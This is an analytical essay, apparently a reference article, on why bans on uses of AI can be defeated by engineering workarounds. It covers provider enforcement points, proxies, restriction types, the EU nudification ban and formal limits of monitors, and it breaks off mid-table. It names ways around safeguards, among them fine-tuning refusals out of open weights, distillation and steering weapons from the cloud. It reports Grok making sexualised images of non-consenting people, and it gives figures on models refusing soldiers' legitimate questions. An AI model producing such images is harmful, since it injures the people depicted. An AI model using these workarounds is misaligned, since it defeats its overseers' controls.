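# Technical circumvention of use prohibitions: why bans on uses of AI can be defeated by engineering workarounds

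## What a use prohibition is and where it can be enforced

A company forbids customers from using its AI model to direct autonomous weapons, and enforces the rule by keeping the model in a data centre, away from any weapon. A customer gets around this by connecting a weapon to the model over a network.

A use prohibition is a rule in a policy, contract, licence or law that forbids applying an AI system to a stated purpose. Technical circumvention means achieving a forbidden use by changing how the system is built, connected, queried or copied, so that enforcement no longer catches it. One dispute over whether this is possible concerns OpenAI's contract with the US military. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that the contract could not lead to fully autonomous weapons, partly because it covers only cloud deployment, where the model runs in a data centre. OpenAI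 said such weapons would need edge deployment, where the model runs on the device that acts, such as a drone. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that an AI in the cloud can steer a weapon just as a human can steer a drone remotely.

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Most people don't hold the weights and instead send requests to a provider, the organisation that runs a model and offers it to others. Some developers publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a range of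 arrangements between these two forms of access, including services that let customers adjust a model without holding its weights.

A use prohibition is the written form of a use restriction, which leaves an ability in place but forbids or blocks some purposes. A capability restriction instead makes the system unable to do a task, for anyone and for any purpose. For example, a developer might try to impose one by removing certain biological material from the training data. An access restriction limits who may use a system or an ability, for instance by admitting only vetted customers.

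### Where the rules are written

Use prohibitions appear in usage policies, contracts, licences and statutes. A usage policy sets out a provider's rules for its users. The usage policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rules out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A contract binds the parties who sign it. OpenAI's contract bars the military from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

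A developer that releases a model's weights can prohibit some uses in the licence that accompanies them. Meta's licence for its open-weight model Llama 4 incorporates an acceptable-use policy, and a user who violates it can lose the licence. Statutes also bind people who haven't agreed to a licence. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, regardless of who supplies the software. The contributors to Astral Codex Ten knew of no comparable United States statute on autonomous weapons. They found a directive of the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), which the department can rewrite.

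The texts are numerous but have much in common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies for Llama 4, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. All five forbid infringement or harm, breaches of law, and deceit. Only DeepSeek's policy has a separate entry for military use, only Gemma's has one for sexually explicit material, and only Stable Diffusion's has entries for medical and legal uses. The sanctions also vary, from warnings and removal (Qwen) to termination (Llama 4).

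Many models have no acceptable-use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of these, 425 stated a licence, but only 106 (21.2%) came with an acceptable-use policy. Qwen models made up another 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the models' description pages nor their licences mention it, and most of the models have a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights for any purpose. Even where a model has a usage policy, a court might not hold users to it.

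Most entries in the five-policy comparison are defined by a purpose or a consequence, such as military, exploitative, discriminating or harmful use. Sexually explicit material is an exception, because a program can detect it from the picture or text itself. For the rest, the enforcer has to look for signs of the use somewhere between the user's request and its effect in the world.

### The path of a request

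Suppose the drone in the opening case carries a camera, and its control software sends the images to the model and asks which way to fly. The request comes from an account, so the provider can check who holds the account, monitor that customer's behavior over time, and end the service. The provider can also screen the content of the request before the model processes it, usually with a classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as allowed or forbidden.

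The model then processes the request, and the check at this stage is in its weights. Developers train models to decline certain requests, a behaviour called refusal. They do this mainly through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour, typically guided by human ratings of its answers. A provider can also monitor the model's internal computations, or the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Bengio and colleagues list both kinds of monitoring among the available safeguards but describe them as unreliable so far.

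The model produces an answer, in this case a heading, which a second classifier can inspect before the control software turns it into a movement of the aircraft. An operator can also add a check at this last step by requiring a person's approval, or by sandboxing, which limits what the system's outputs can affect. Bengio and colleagues point out that decisions sometimes come too fast for human review, that reviewers tend to trust the machine too much, and that sandboxing does not work for an application that must act directly in the world. Sandboxing is therefore unsuitable for steering a drone.

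Who controls these points depends on who runs the model.

| Point on the path | What a check can examine | The provider runs the model | A customer runs it on a closed network | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Identity, pattern of use | Provider | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Request | Words, images, files | Provider | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Model | Refusals, internal computations | Provider | Provider up to delivery and at each update; customer in between | Developer up to release; afterwards whoever runs the copy |
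| Answer | Text, code, commands | Provider | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Action | What the answer sets in motion | Customer, apart from tools that the provider hosts | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |

The last row hardly changes across the columns. Even a provider that runs everything itself normally cannot see what happens to an answer after sending it, which is when the forbidden use takes place. In the example, the provider sees an image and a heading, an exchange that could also come from a crop survey.

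On a closed network, the provider also loses the earlier enforcement points. Axios reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company has no visibility into the system, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch". The company still has influence over the product it delivers. According to the appeals court's order of April 2026, excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Pentagon relies on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. A provider can therefore train a new version to refuse more or less without seeing what the customer asks of it.

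Whether a system belongs in this column depends on who operates the checks, not on whether the system is secret. OpenAI also agreed to serve classified environments, but it says that under its terms it runs the safety software and updates the classifiers. Outsiders can rarely verify how well such checks work, even in ordinary commercial services. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, and found that the use and impact of models after release were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

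A developer's last chance to enforce a use prohibition on an open-weight model is at release. Users can then remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, or delete the accompanying code that blocks harmful uses, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, but according to Bengio and colleagues, this is a real obstacle for casual users and a weak one for determined users, who may find the files elsewhere. Chae and colleagues add that developers often have no practical way to monitor what others build with these models, or even to detect a violation.

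A customer of a provider-run service can also move towards the right-hand column by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model imitates the original to some degree, and its owner holds the weights, so requests to it never pass through the original provider's accounts or classifiers.

### Checking a proxy in place of the use

A provider mostly can't see the use itself, so it enforces a prohibition by checking a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for the use. An account holder's identity is a proxy for what that person intends, and the wording of a request is a proxy for its purpose. In OpenAI's argument about weapons, the place where the model runs is a proxy for the job it does.

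A good proxy accompanies the forbidden use most of the time, and checking for it stops many people who are careless or only mildly motivated. Bengio and colleagues rate filters on requests and answers as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that some attacks get past them. A provider that cuts off accounts for suspicious behaviour may also cut off legitimate users, such as researchers testing the model's safety.

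How much protection a proxy gives depends on how hard it is for a user to change the feature while keeping the use. If a weapon could work only with the model on board, a ban on edge deployment would be nearly as good as a ban on the weapon. But if the weapon can reach the model over a network, the ban mainly determines how engineers build the system.

### Circumvention, breach and reinterpretation

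A user can breach a prohibition openly, without disguising the use. The remedy is then legal or commercial. When asked what would happen if the government violated its contract, OpenAI answered that it could terminate the agreement and that it did not expect a violation. With a downloaded model, open breach requires no engineering because no one is checking. Users have a reason to engineer a workaround only where some check would otherwise catch them.

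In reinterpretation, the user leaves the system unchanged and argues that the rule, properly read, does not cover the use. The 2026 dispute over "all lawful use" was largely about this possibility. A January 2026 Pentagon memo, quoted in the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy, called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing,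 according to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

According to Astral Codex Ten, a company might object to a customer's promise to obey the law because officials can read ordinary words very narrowly. By its account, the government is not allowed to deliberately amass Americans' communications, but it may keep those it obtains "incidentally" and then search them for particular people. The government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean only searching such databases wholesale, which it says it does not do, and "collecting" to mean searching the data rather than gathering it. A Director of National Intelligence could therefore deny under oath that the National Security Agency collects data on millions of Americans. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the practice has a technical basis, since it is often hard to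 tell before intercepting internet traffic whether it bears on a foreign target. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told Scientific American that the words in the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans" only seem simple.

The rules on weapons are similarly open to interpretation. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ from one weapon to another, and the institution that wants the weapon decides what level is appropriate.

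The same drone can therefore be classified in different ways. If the rule forbids directing autonomous weapons, a customer who steers the drone from a data centre to get past a location check is using technical circumvention. A customer who argues that the drone is not autonomous in the relevant sense, because an officer who approved the mission in the morning has exercised appropriate judgment, is reinterpreting the rule. If the rule forbids only running the model aboard a weapon, the customer who runs it in a data centre has complied, and the fault lies with whoever based the rule on a proxy.

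Clearer drafting can rule out a narrow reading of a prohibition. On 2 March 2026, days after announcing its agreement, OpenAI published additional language that extends the ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans to the use of commercially bought personal data, a practice critics had singled out as lawful. Such wording strengthens the provider's case once it knows of a violation, but it does not help the provider find out what a customer has connected to the model.

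## Restricting what a system can do and restricting what it may be used for

A provider that cannot find out what a customer has connected to its model could instead remove the ability the customer needs. For example, a model that cannot interpret aerial photographs cannot use them to steer a weapon, wherever it runs. But it also cannot use them to survey crops or find a lost hiker, and most people who want aerial photographs interpreted want it for purposes like these.

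### Three restrictions and some hard cases

Any use of an AI system involves a user, a task and a purpose. A capability restriction limits which tasks the system can perform, an access restriction limits who can use it, and a use restriction limits the purposes it may be used for. For example, a use restriction may allow a customer to write emails with a model but prohibit emails that defraud their recipients.

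Some safeguards are hard to classify, and a useful test is to ask what the user would get if the safeguard failed. When a model refuses every question about nerve agents, the knowledge is still in the weights, and if the refusal fails, the user can get all of it. Refusal is therefore a use restriction, though an ordinary user may see it as a capability restriction because nobody gets an answer, whatever their reason for asking. It is often clumsy, blocking permitted purposes along with forbidden ones.

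Training a model without information about nerve agents is a capability restriction, because the model can then provide little information about them. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) mentions two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers removed sexual images from the training data. It describes such models as performing poorly at the unwanted task rather than being unable to do it. Some abilities are also too general to remove. A model that can write a business email can write a fraudulent one, and there is no separate body of knowledge about fraudulent emails that a developer could leave out.

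An access restriction controls who gets an ability but not what they do with it. Suppose a drug-discovery model shows highly toxic compounds only to approved researchers. For everyone else, this has the same effect as removing the ability from the model. The approved researchers can still use it for purposes nobody approved, so a provider will usually add a use restriction, such as a promise to work only on antidotes.

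Anderljung and Hazell use the term "capability restrictions" more broadly, to cover all three kinds as well as limits on the computing power and physical materials that a misuser needs. They defend early intervention, meaning any measure taken before a misuse occurs that changes what people are able to do.

### The case for intervening early

Their argument starts from a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. Someone who wants to do harm with AI first needs the means, which usually include things other than AI. A design for a toxin, for example, is useless without the ingredients. The person then carries out the misuse, which causes harm, for instance when people see a fake image and believe it. Afterwards, others can respond by punishing the perpetrator or changing the rules. With fake images, a developer can intervene early by making the generator bad at producing them, a social media platform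 can detect and remove them later, and a court can act after the harm is done.

Later interventions are usually more precise because more facts are available by then. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the provider often lacks the context to tell which. After a break-in, investigators have much more evidence. Anderljung and Hazell note that societies mostly punish crimes after the fact for this reason. Exceptions include the virtual boundaries that commercial drones are programmed not to cross and an international treaty that restricts the ingredients of chemical weapons.

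Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

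The formula simplifies to the harm a measure prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. If the result is above 1, the measure is better than doing nothing.

Suppose 10,000 people use an ability legitimately and 10 misuse it. Removing the ability stops all 10 misusers but also shuts out all 10,000 legitimate users, or 1,000 for each misuser stopped. A filter that stops 7 misusers and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate users shuts out 100 of them, or about 14 for each misuser stopped. If both measures fully stop whatever they catch, removal has a Targetedness Ratio of 1 (100% ÷ 100%) and the filter has a ratio of 70 (70% ÷ 1%).

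Suppose the ability is worth 1 unit to each legitimate user, and each misuse causes 100 units of harm. The filter prevents 700 units of harm but deprives legitimate users of 100 units of value. Removal prevents 1,000 units of harm but deprives them of 10,000 units of value, which is worse than doing nothing. But suppose instead that one of the ten misusers would cause 1,000,000 units of harm, and nobody knows which one. The filter has a 30% chance of missing that person.

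| Measure | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users shut out | Net benefit if every misuse is ordinary | Expected net benefit if one misuse is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | 7 | 100 | +600 | +700,530 |
| Removal | 10 | 10,000 | −9,000 | +990,900 |

When a catastrophe is possible, removal is the better choice, even though it shuts out 1,000 legitimate users for each misuser it stops and the filter has a better ratio. The ratio compares each measure with doing nothing, but choosing between the measures requires comparing them with each other. Removal stops 3 more misusers than the filter and shuts out 9,900 more legitimate users, so it is better than the filter once the average harm per misuser exceeds 3,300 units.

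The answer changes again if misusers have an alternative. Suppose each of them had a 99% chance of finding the same ability in an illicit copy that legitimate users would not use. Removal would then prevent about 10,009 units of harm but lose 10,000 units of benefit to legitimate users, while the filter would prevent about 7,006 and lose 100. The filter would be far better, even with the catastrophic misuser in the group.

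The example also assumes a good filter. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier meant to recognise AI-written text. It caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text, a ratio of about 3. In the example, a misuse filter with that accuracy would block about 346 legitimate users for each misuser it stopped.

Anderljung and Hazell favour early intervention when later measures do not work well enough, the harm is large, and a targeted measure is available. Later measures work poorly against nuclear weapons, for example, because defences are poor and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to stop the weapons from spreading. The harm from DeepNude, an app for removing the clothes from photographs of people, is large compared with its benefits, so little of value is lost by taking that ability away.

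Harm can also be large even where the legitimate uses are worth more. In 2021 two researchers used a drug-discovery model to produce a list of over 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would keep such models on a provider's servers, withhold compounds above a certain toxicity, approve legitimate researchers individually and log the results. They accept that some people could get around these restrictions by training their own models. They expect measures outside AI, such as having chemical suppliers screen orders, to be more effective.

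The most targeted measures hardly affect legitimate users. A watermark does not itself prevent misuse, but it helps a platform find a generated image later. A provider can also judge an account by many requests instead of one. Anderljung and Hazell add that detection works better when users do not know its details, because people who know the exact limit can stay just within it. That advice conflicts with the demand that providers disclose how they enforce their rules.

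### Harm that depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that restrictions inside a model can do little against misuse, because the model lacks the information needed to tell whether a use is harmful. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email gets the recipient to click on a link or open an attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, and the user does not have to show that to the model. The model therefore cannot reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write any emails.

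Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could help with disinformation, because a propagandist can add misleading context to its summaries of true news stories. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content.

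Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where a model's output causes harm. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Providers can also review accounts after the fact, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine and sometimes the attack itself.

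They allow some exceptions. Sexual material involving children is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse it without any context. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model lacks information about whether the person depicted has agreed. They still think refusing all nude images is a worthwhile trade, unlike refusing all emails.

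Anderljung and Hazell make the same comparison, and the two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Anderljung and Hazell doubt that a model can distinguish phishing from marketing, and they would monitor accounts over time. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their view, so the dispute is mostly about how many there are.

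Biological and chemical weapons are the hardest case. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what it would take to be sure that a model could not help an attacker. That certainty is out of reach, but a restriction can be worthwhile without being certain to work. If few people have a legitimate reason to make a small set of requests, and answering them could contribute to mass deaths, blocking those requests may be justified even though an attacker can still ask about general laboratory technique. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a competent attacker will ask only the general questions, so the restriction mainly stops incompetent attackers.

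Their argument also depends on a factual premise from March 2024, that the dangerous information was already on the internet and the difficult parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. The better models become at guiding people through such practical work, the less this premise supports leaving the models unrestricted. Later defences also place a burden on people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that because any video might now be AI-generated, everyone has to change how they judge whether one is authentic.

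The premise matters because of what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. In the invented example, the marginal risk was low because there was a 99% chance of finding the ability elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor report that openly released models add little risk when used to search automatically for software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk when used to make intimate images without consent.

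### Refusals of legitimate military questions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that restrictions in models would fail in both directions, missing misuse and refusing innocent requests. In March 2026, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues measured the second kind of failure in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. The researchers put these questions to 31 public models. A program searched each reply for phrases typical of refusals. When it found one, another model classified the reply as a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

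Only three of the 31 models answered more than half of the questions, and ten answered fewer than 10%. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, and OpenAI's GPT 5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2%, refused 45.1% and evaded 12.8%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the questions, probably because a separate filter blocked a reply. FitzGerald and colleagues count these blank responses separately because a provider can remove a filter for a military customer much more easily than it can change a model's trained behaviour.

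The veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse, so these refusal rates don't represent everyday use. Newer models have also come out since. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. When they had other models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, the refusal rates were lower. DeepSeek R1 answered 86.7% of the variations, and GPT 5.2 answered 15.9%, up from 4.2% of the originals.

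The benchmark also does not measure how much misuse the refusals prevent, because it contains no matching questions from people with bad intentions. Its questions count as legitimate because soldiers would ask them. But a public model usually cannot verify that a user is a soldier, and a stranger who asks about terrorist tactics might reasonably get a different answer. This is an argument for restricting access so that verified military users get a model that refuses less. Everyone else would still get refusals, including historians and journalists with the same questions.

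### The EU ban on nudification apps

Intimate images made without consent are a good test of how to write such a rule, because the harm depends on whether the person consented, which the image does not show. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

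For intimate images, the text forbids some things because of their purpose and others because a safeguard is missing, depending on who is acting.

| Who acts | What the law forbids | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an app intended for making such images | Putting it on the market or into service | Purpose |
| Provider of a general image generator | Offering it without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result | Missing safeguard |
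| Deployer (an organisation or professional using the system) | Using any system to make such images, even one with good safeguards | Purpose |
| Developer building the ability to generate images | Nothing | None |

The last row follows from the Act's explanatory recitals, which state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. The Act therefore does not require providers to restrict what a system can do, although they may choose to. The recitals suggest safeguards including cleaning the training data, refusals, filters and monitoring for abuse. A deployer who uses a poorly protected system for lawful images is not in breach. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a private individual who makes an unlawful image at home is subject to criminal law instead.

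Under the provision on safeguards, a provider is responsible if someone can produce the images "without requiring significant technical modification" of the system. The provider must anticipate workarounds that require less modification than that, and correct those that come to light. If a user has to rebuild the system first, the original provider has a much stronger defence. Anyone who offers the rebuilt version for making such images becomes the provider of a banned app.

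In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had called for a similar division on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argued that no provider can guarantee that its safeguards will hold, so liability should fall on providers without adequate safeguards and on those who remove them. It is not yet settled how much modification counts as significant. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

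Evidence of consent still has to come from outside the image. For systems intended to produce intimate images, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Semenzin, a commentator quoted by Tech Policy Press, wants anyone who creates or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove its absence after the image has spread.

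Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. But these sites exist for the forbidden purpose, so regulators can identify them without a technical test and need only a way to reach the operators or block access.

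### Grok after its image limits

The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which is built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users used Grok to undress people in photographs and posted the results. X first responded by restricting access. By 9 January 2026 it had limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, but anyone could still generate images without a subscription in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Subscribers did not need the consent of the person in the photograph to meet the new requirement, and users who did not want to pay could switch to the app.

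X then restricted the content itself, eventually blocking altered images of "real people in revealing clothing" worldwide, according to the news report *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. After X announced the new curbs, nine reporters from Reuters (2026) tested whether Grok would still make sexualised images of people who had not consented. Grok's public account on X was producing fewer of them, but the chatbot still made them on request, even after warnings that the people shown were vulnerable or would feel humiliated, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

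Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model normally does not know whether someone has consented, but missing context cannot explain this result, because the reporters told Grok that the subjects had not consented and it usually complied anyway. The rivals' refusals show that a working safeguard was technically possible. X had restricted Grok where the images were most visible but left the ability to make them available through another route.

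The tests took place ten months before the EU ban applied, so they don't show how Grok behaves under it, but they suggest how a regulator might apply the rule on safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A side-by-side test against competing systems can help assess both criteria.

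However, the ban does not cover all the images in the scandal that led to it. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis or lingerie, and the recitals exclude partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Within those limits, a provider that follows only the statute could let its system put a stranger in underwear. X's own rule on revealing clothing is stricter than the law.

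## Why a system cannot read a user's purpose from the request

The reporters who tested Grok told it that the people in the photographs had not consented. Most people who want a forbidden result will not volunteer that. They can leave the purpose out of the request or state a harmless one, and the provider has to decide whether to allow the request from the information they do give.

### The argument and its bound

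A monitor, in what follows, is anything that decides from a record of requests and answers whether to allow a use. It may be a classifier, a model's trained refusal or an employee who reads logs. The argument that no monitor can reliably enforce a rule about purpose has three steps:

1. The monitor sees only the record.
2. A permitted use and a forbidden use can produce the same record.
3. The monitor must then treat both uses alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

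People with different purposes can make the same request. In Anthropic's Project Pilot experiments, a model flew a four-rotor drone through an office, found a person from a photograph and followed them. Anthropic describes the ability as dual-use, because officials or private individuals could abuse it. A team searching for a missing child might send the same kind of photograph as a stalker and get the same flight commands. The same is true of written questions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, pairs single questions with harmless and malicious scenarios. In one scenario, a camper who wants to learn survival skills asks how to make fire without matches, but an arsonist could ask the question in the same words.

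A short calculation makes the third step exact. Suppose a share q of a group of identical records comes from forbidden uses, and the monitor blocks a share b of the group. It may block all of them, none of them, or some at random. It cannot pick out the forbidden ones, because nothing in the record distinguishes them. Its errors are the forbidden uses it allows and the permitted uses it blocks:

Error rate = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)b = q + (1 − 2q)b

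The error rate is linear in b, so it is lowest when the monitor blocks either nothing, which gives an error rate of q, or everything, which gives 1 − q. Any monitor therefore has an error rate of at least min(q, 1 − q). If 30% of the records are forbidden, the monitor gets at least 30% wrong, and one that decided by coin toss would get 50% wrong. Better training does not lower this bound, because it holds however the monitor decides.

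A low error bound can be misleading. If one record in a thousand is forbidden, the bound is only 0.1%, but the monitor reaches it by allowing everything and so stops no forbidden use.

The two kinds of error also rarely do equal harm. If allowing a forbidden use does harm h and blocking a permitted one does harm c, the lowest possible average harm is the smaller of qh and (1 − q)c. The provider should block the whole group when qh is larger. If h is severe enough, this can justify refusing a request that is nearly always innocent.

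A model can also answer in part. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark, presents each task in benign, dual-use and malicious versions that differ only in the intent they express. Its standard is full help with the benign version and bounded help when the intent is ambiguous. A bounded answer reduces the harm from misjudging a user, because a misuser gets less and a legitimate user still gets something, but both get the same answer. Even a model that met the standard perfectly would be responding to the intent a user expresses, and a misuser can express a benign one.

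The bound applies only within a group of identical records. Some misusers write requests that no permitted user would write, and a monitor can block those without affecting anyone else. But a misuser who knows what permitted requests look like can write one of those instead.

### Rules that a watching program can enforce

Computer scientists studied a related limit long before today's language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a program can enforce by watching another program run and halting it before it breaks one. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

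Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. First, whether a run of the program breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on other possible runs. Second, a breach in a partial run must be permanent, because the program might end before a later step could repair it. Third, every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, so that the monitor can halt it at that point. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens.

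Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file yet. Until then it allows everything, and afterwards it halts the program at the first attempt to send. A rule against leaking secrets is harder to enforce, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever, because the program might still grant access later. Adding a deadline turns this rule into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it, because halting the program does not stop time from passing.

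Schneider's definitions show why a monitor cannot enforce a rule about a user's purpose, although Schneider does not discuss purposes. In this theory a run is a sequence of steps, so two runs with the same steps are the same run. A rule that allowed the rescue team's request and forbade the stalker's would have to both allow and forbid the same run. Basin et al. (2012), who refined the theory, summarise the requirement that the sequence of system actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies. The rule would make sense if the definition of a run were extended to include what the user does with the answer, but the provider's monitor could then no longer observe every step. Later researchers designed monitors that insert or suppress steps instead of halting the program. These can enforce some additional rules, but they still depend on the steps they can observe.

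A provider can instead enforce a stricter rule than the one it cares about. For example, it could ban locating people in aerial images. A monitor could check for that, and the ban would also cover locating people in order to attack them. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may stop runs that the original rule permits, and in the extreme case it allows nothing at all. Many substitute rules also fail to cover every prohibited use. A ban on running the model aboard a drone blocks some permitted uses and still misses weapons that reach the model over a network.

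Even an enforceable rule depends on a complete definition of what it forbids. The rule about files works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. If the designers miss one, a program can use it to send a message that the monitor does not recognise as one.

### When an auditor can rule a purpose out

A monitor has to decide before the answer goes out, whereas an auditor reviews a finished log and can investigate the circumstances. Privacy law relies on these audits because it often limits the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data. Under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, a doctor may open a patient's record for treatment but not for gossip. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) observed in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that a doctor may do the same things for different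 purposes, so an auditor who sees only the actions can never be sure of the purpose.

The auditor can still sometimes rule a purpose out. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing define an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. They formalise this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what follows. Each action has a reward measuring how far it serves the purpose, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. An action can be for the purpose only if it belongs to a plan that maximises the expected total reward and has no superfluous steps.

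Their example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. Sending a patient's X-ray to the practice might help the patient and also earns the doctor money. In the model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor must send it to the practice, which reaches a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 units.

Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the doctor sent it away before making the diagnosis. A doctor planning only for treatment would have made the diagnosis immediately, for a reward of 12 units. If one step of delay reduces the reward by 10%, sending the X-ray first lowers it to 10.8. No optimal plan for treatment includes sending the X-ray first, so the auditor can conclude that the doctor broke the rule.

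If the X-ray were unclear, a doctor would send it to the practice whether planning for treatment or for profit. The logs would be identical in both cases, so the doctor would have what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

What an audit can prove also depends on how the rule is worded.

| Rule | No plan for the named purpose fits the log | Some plan for it fits the log |
|---|---|---|
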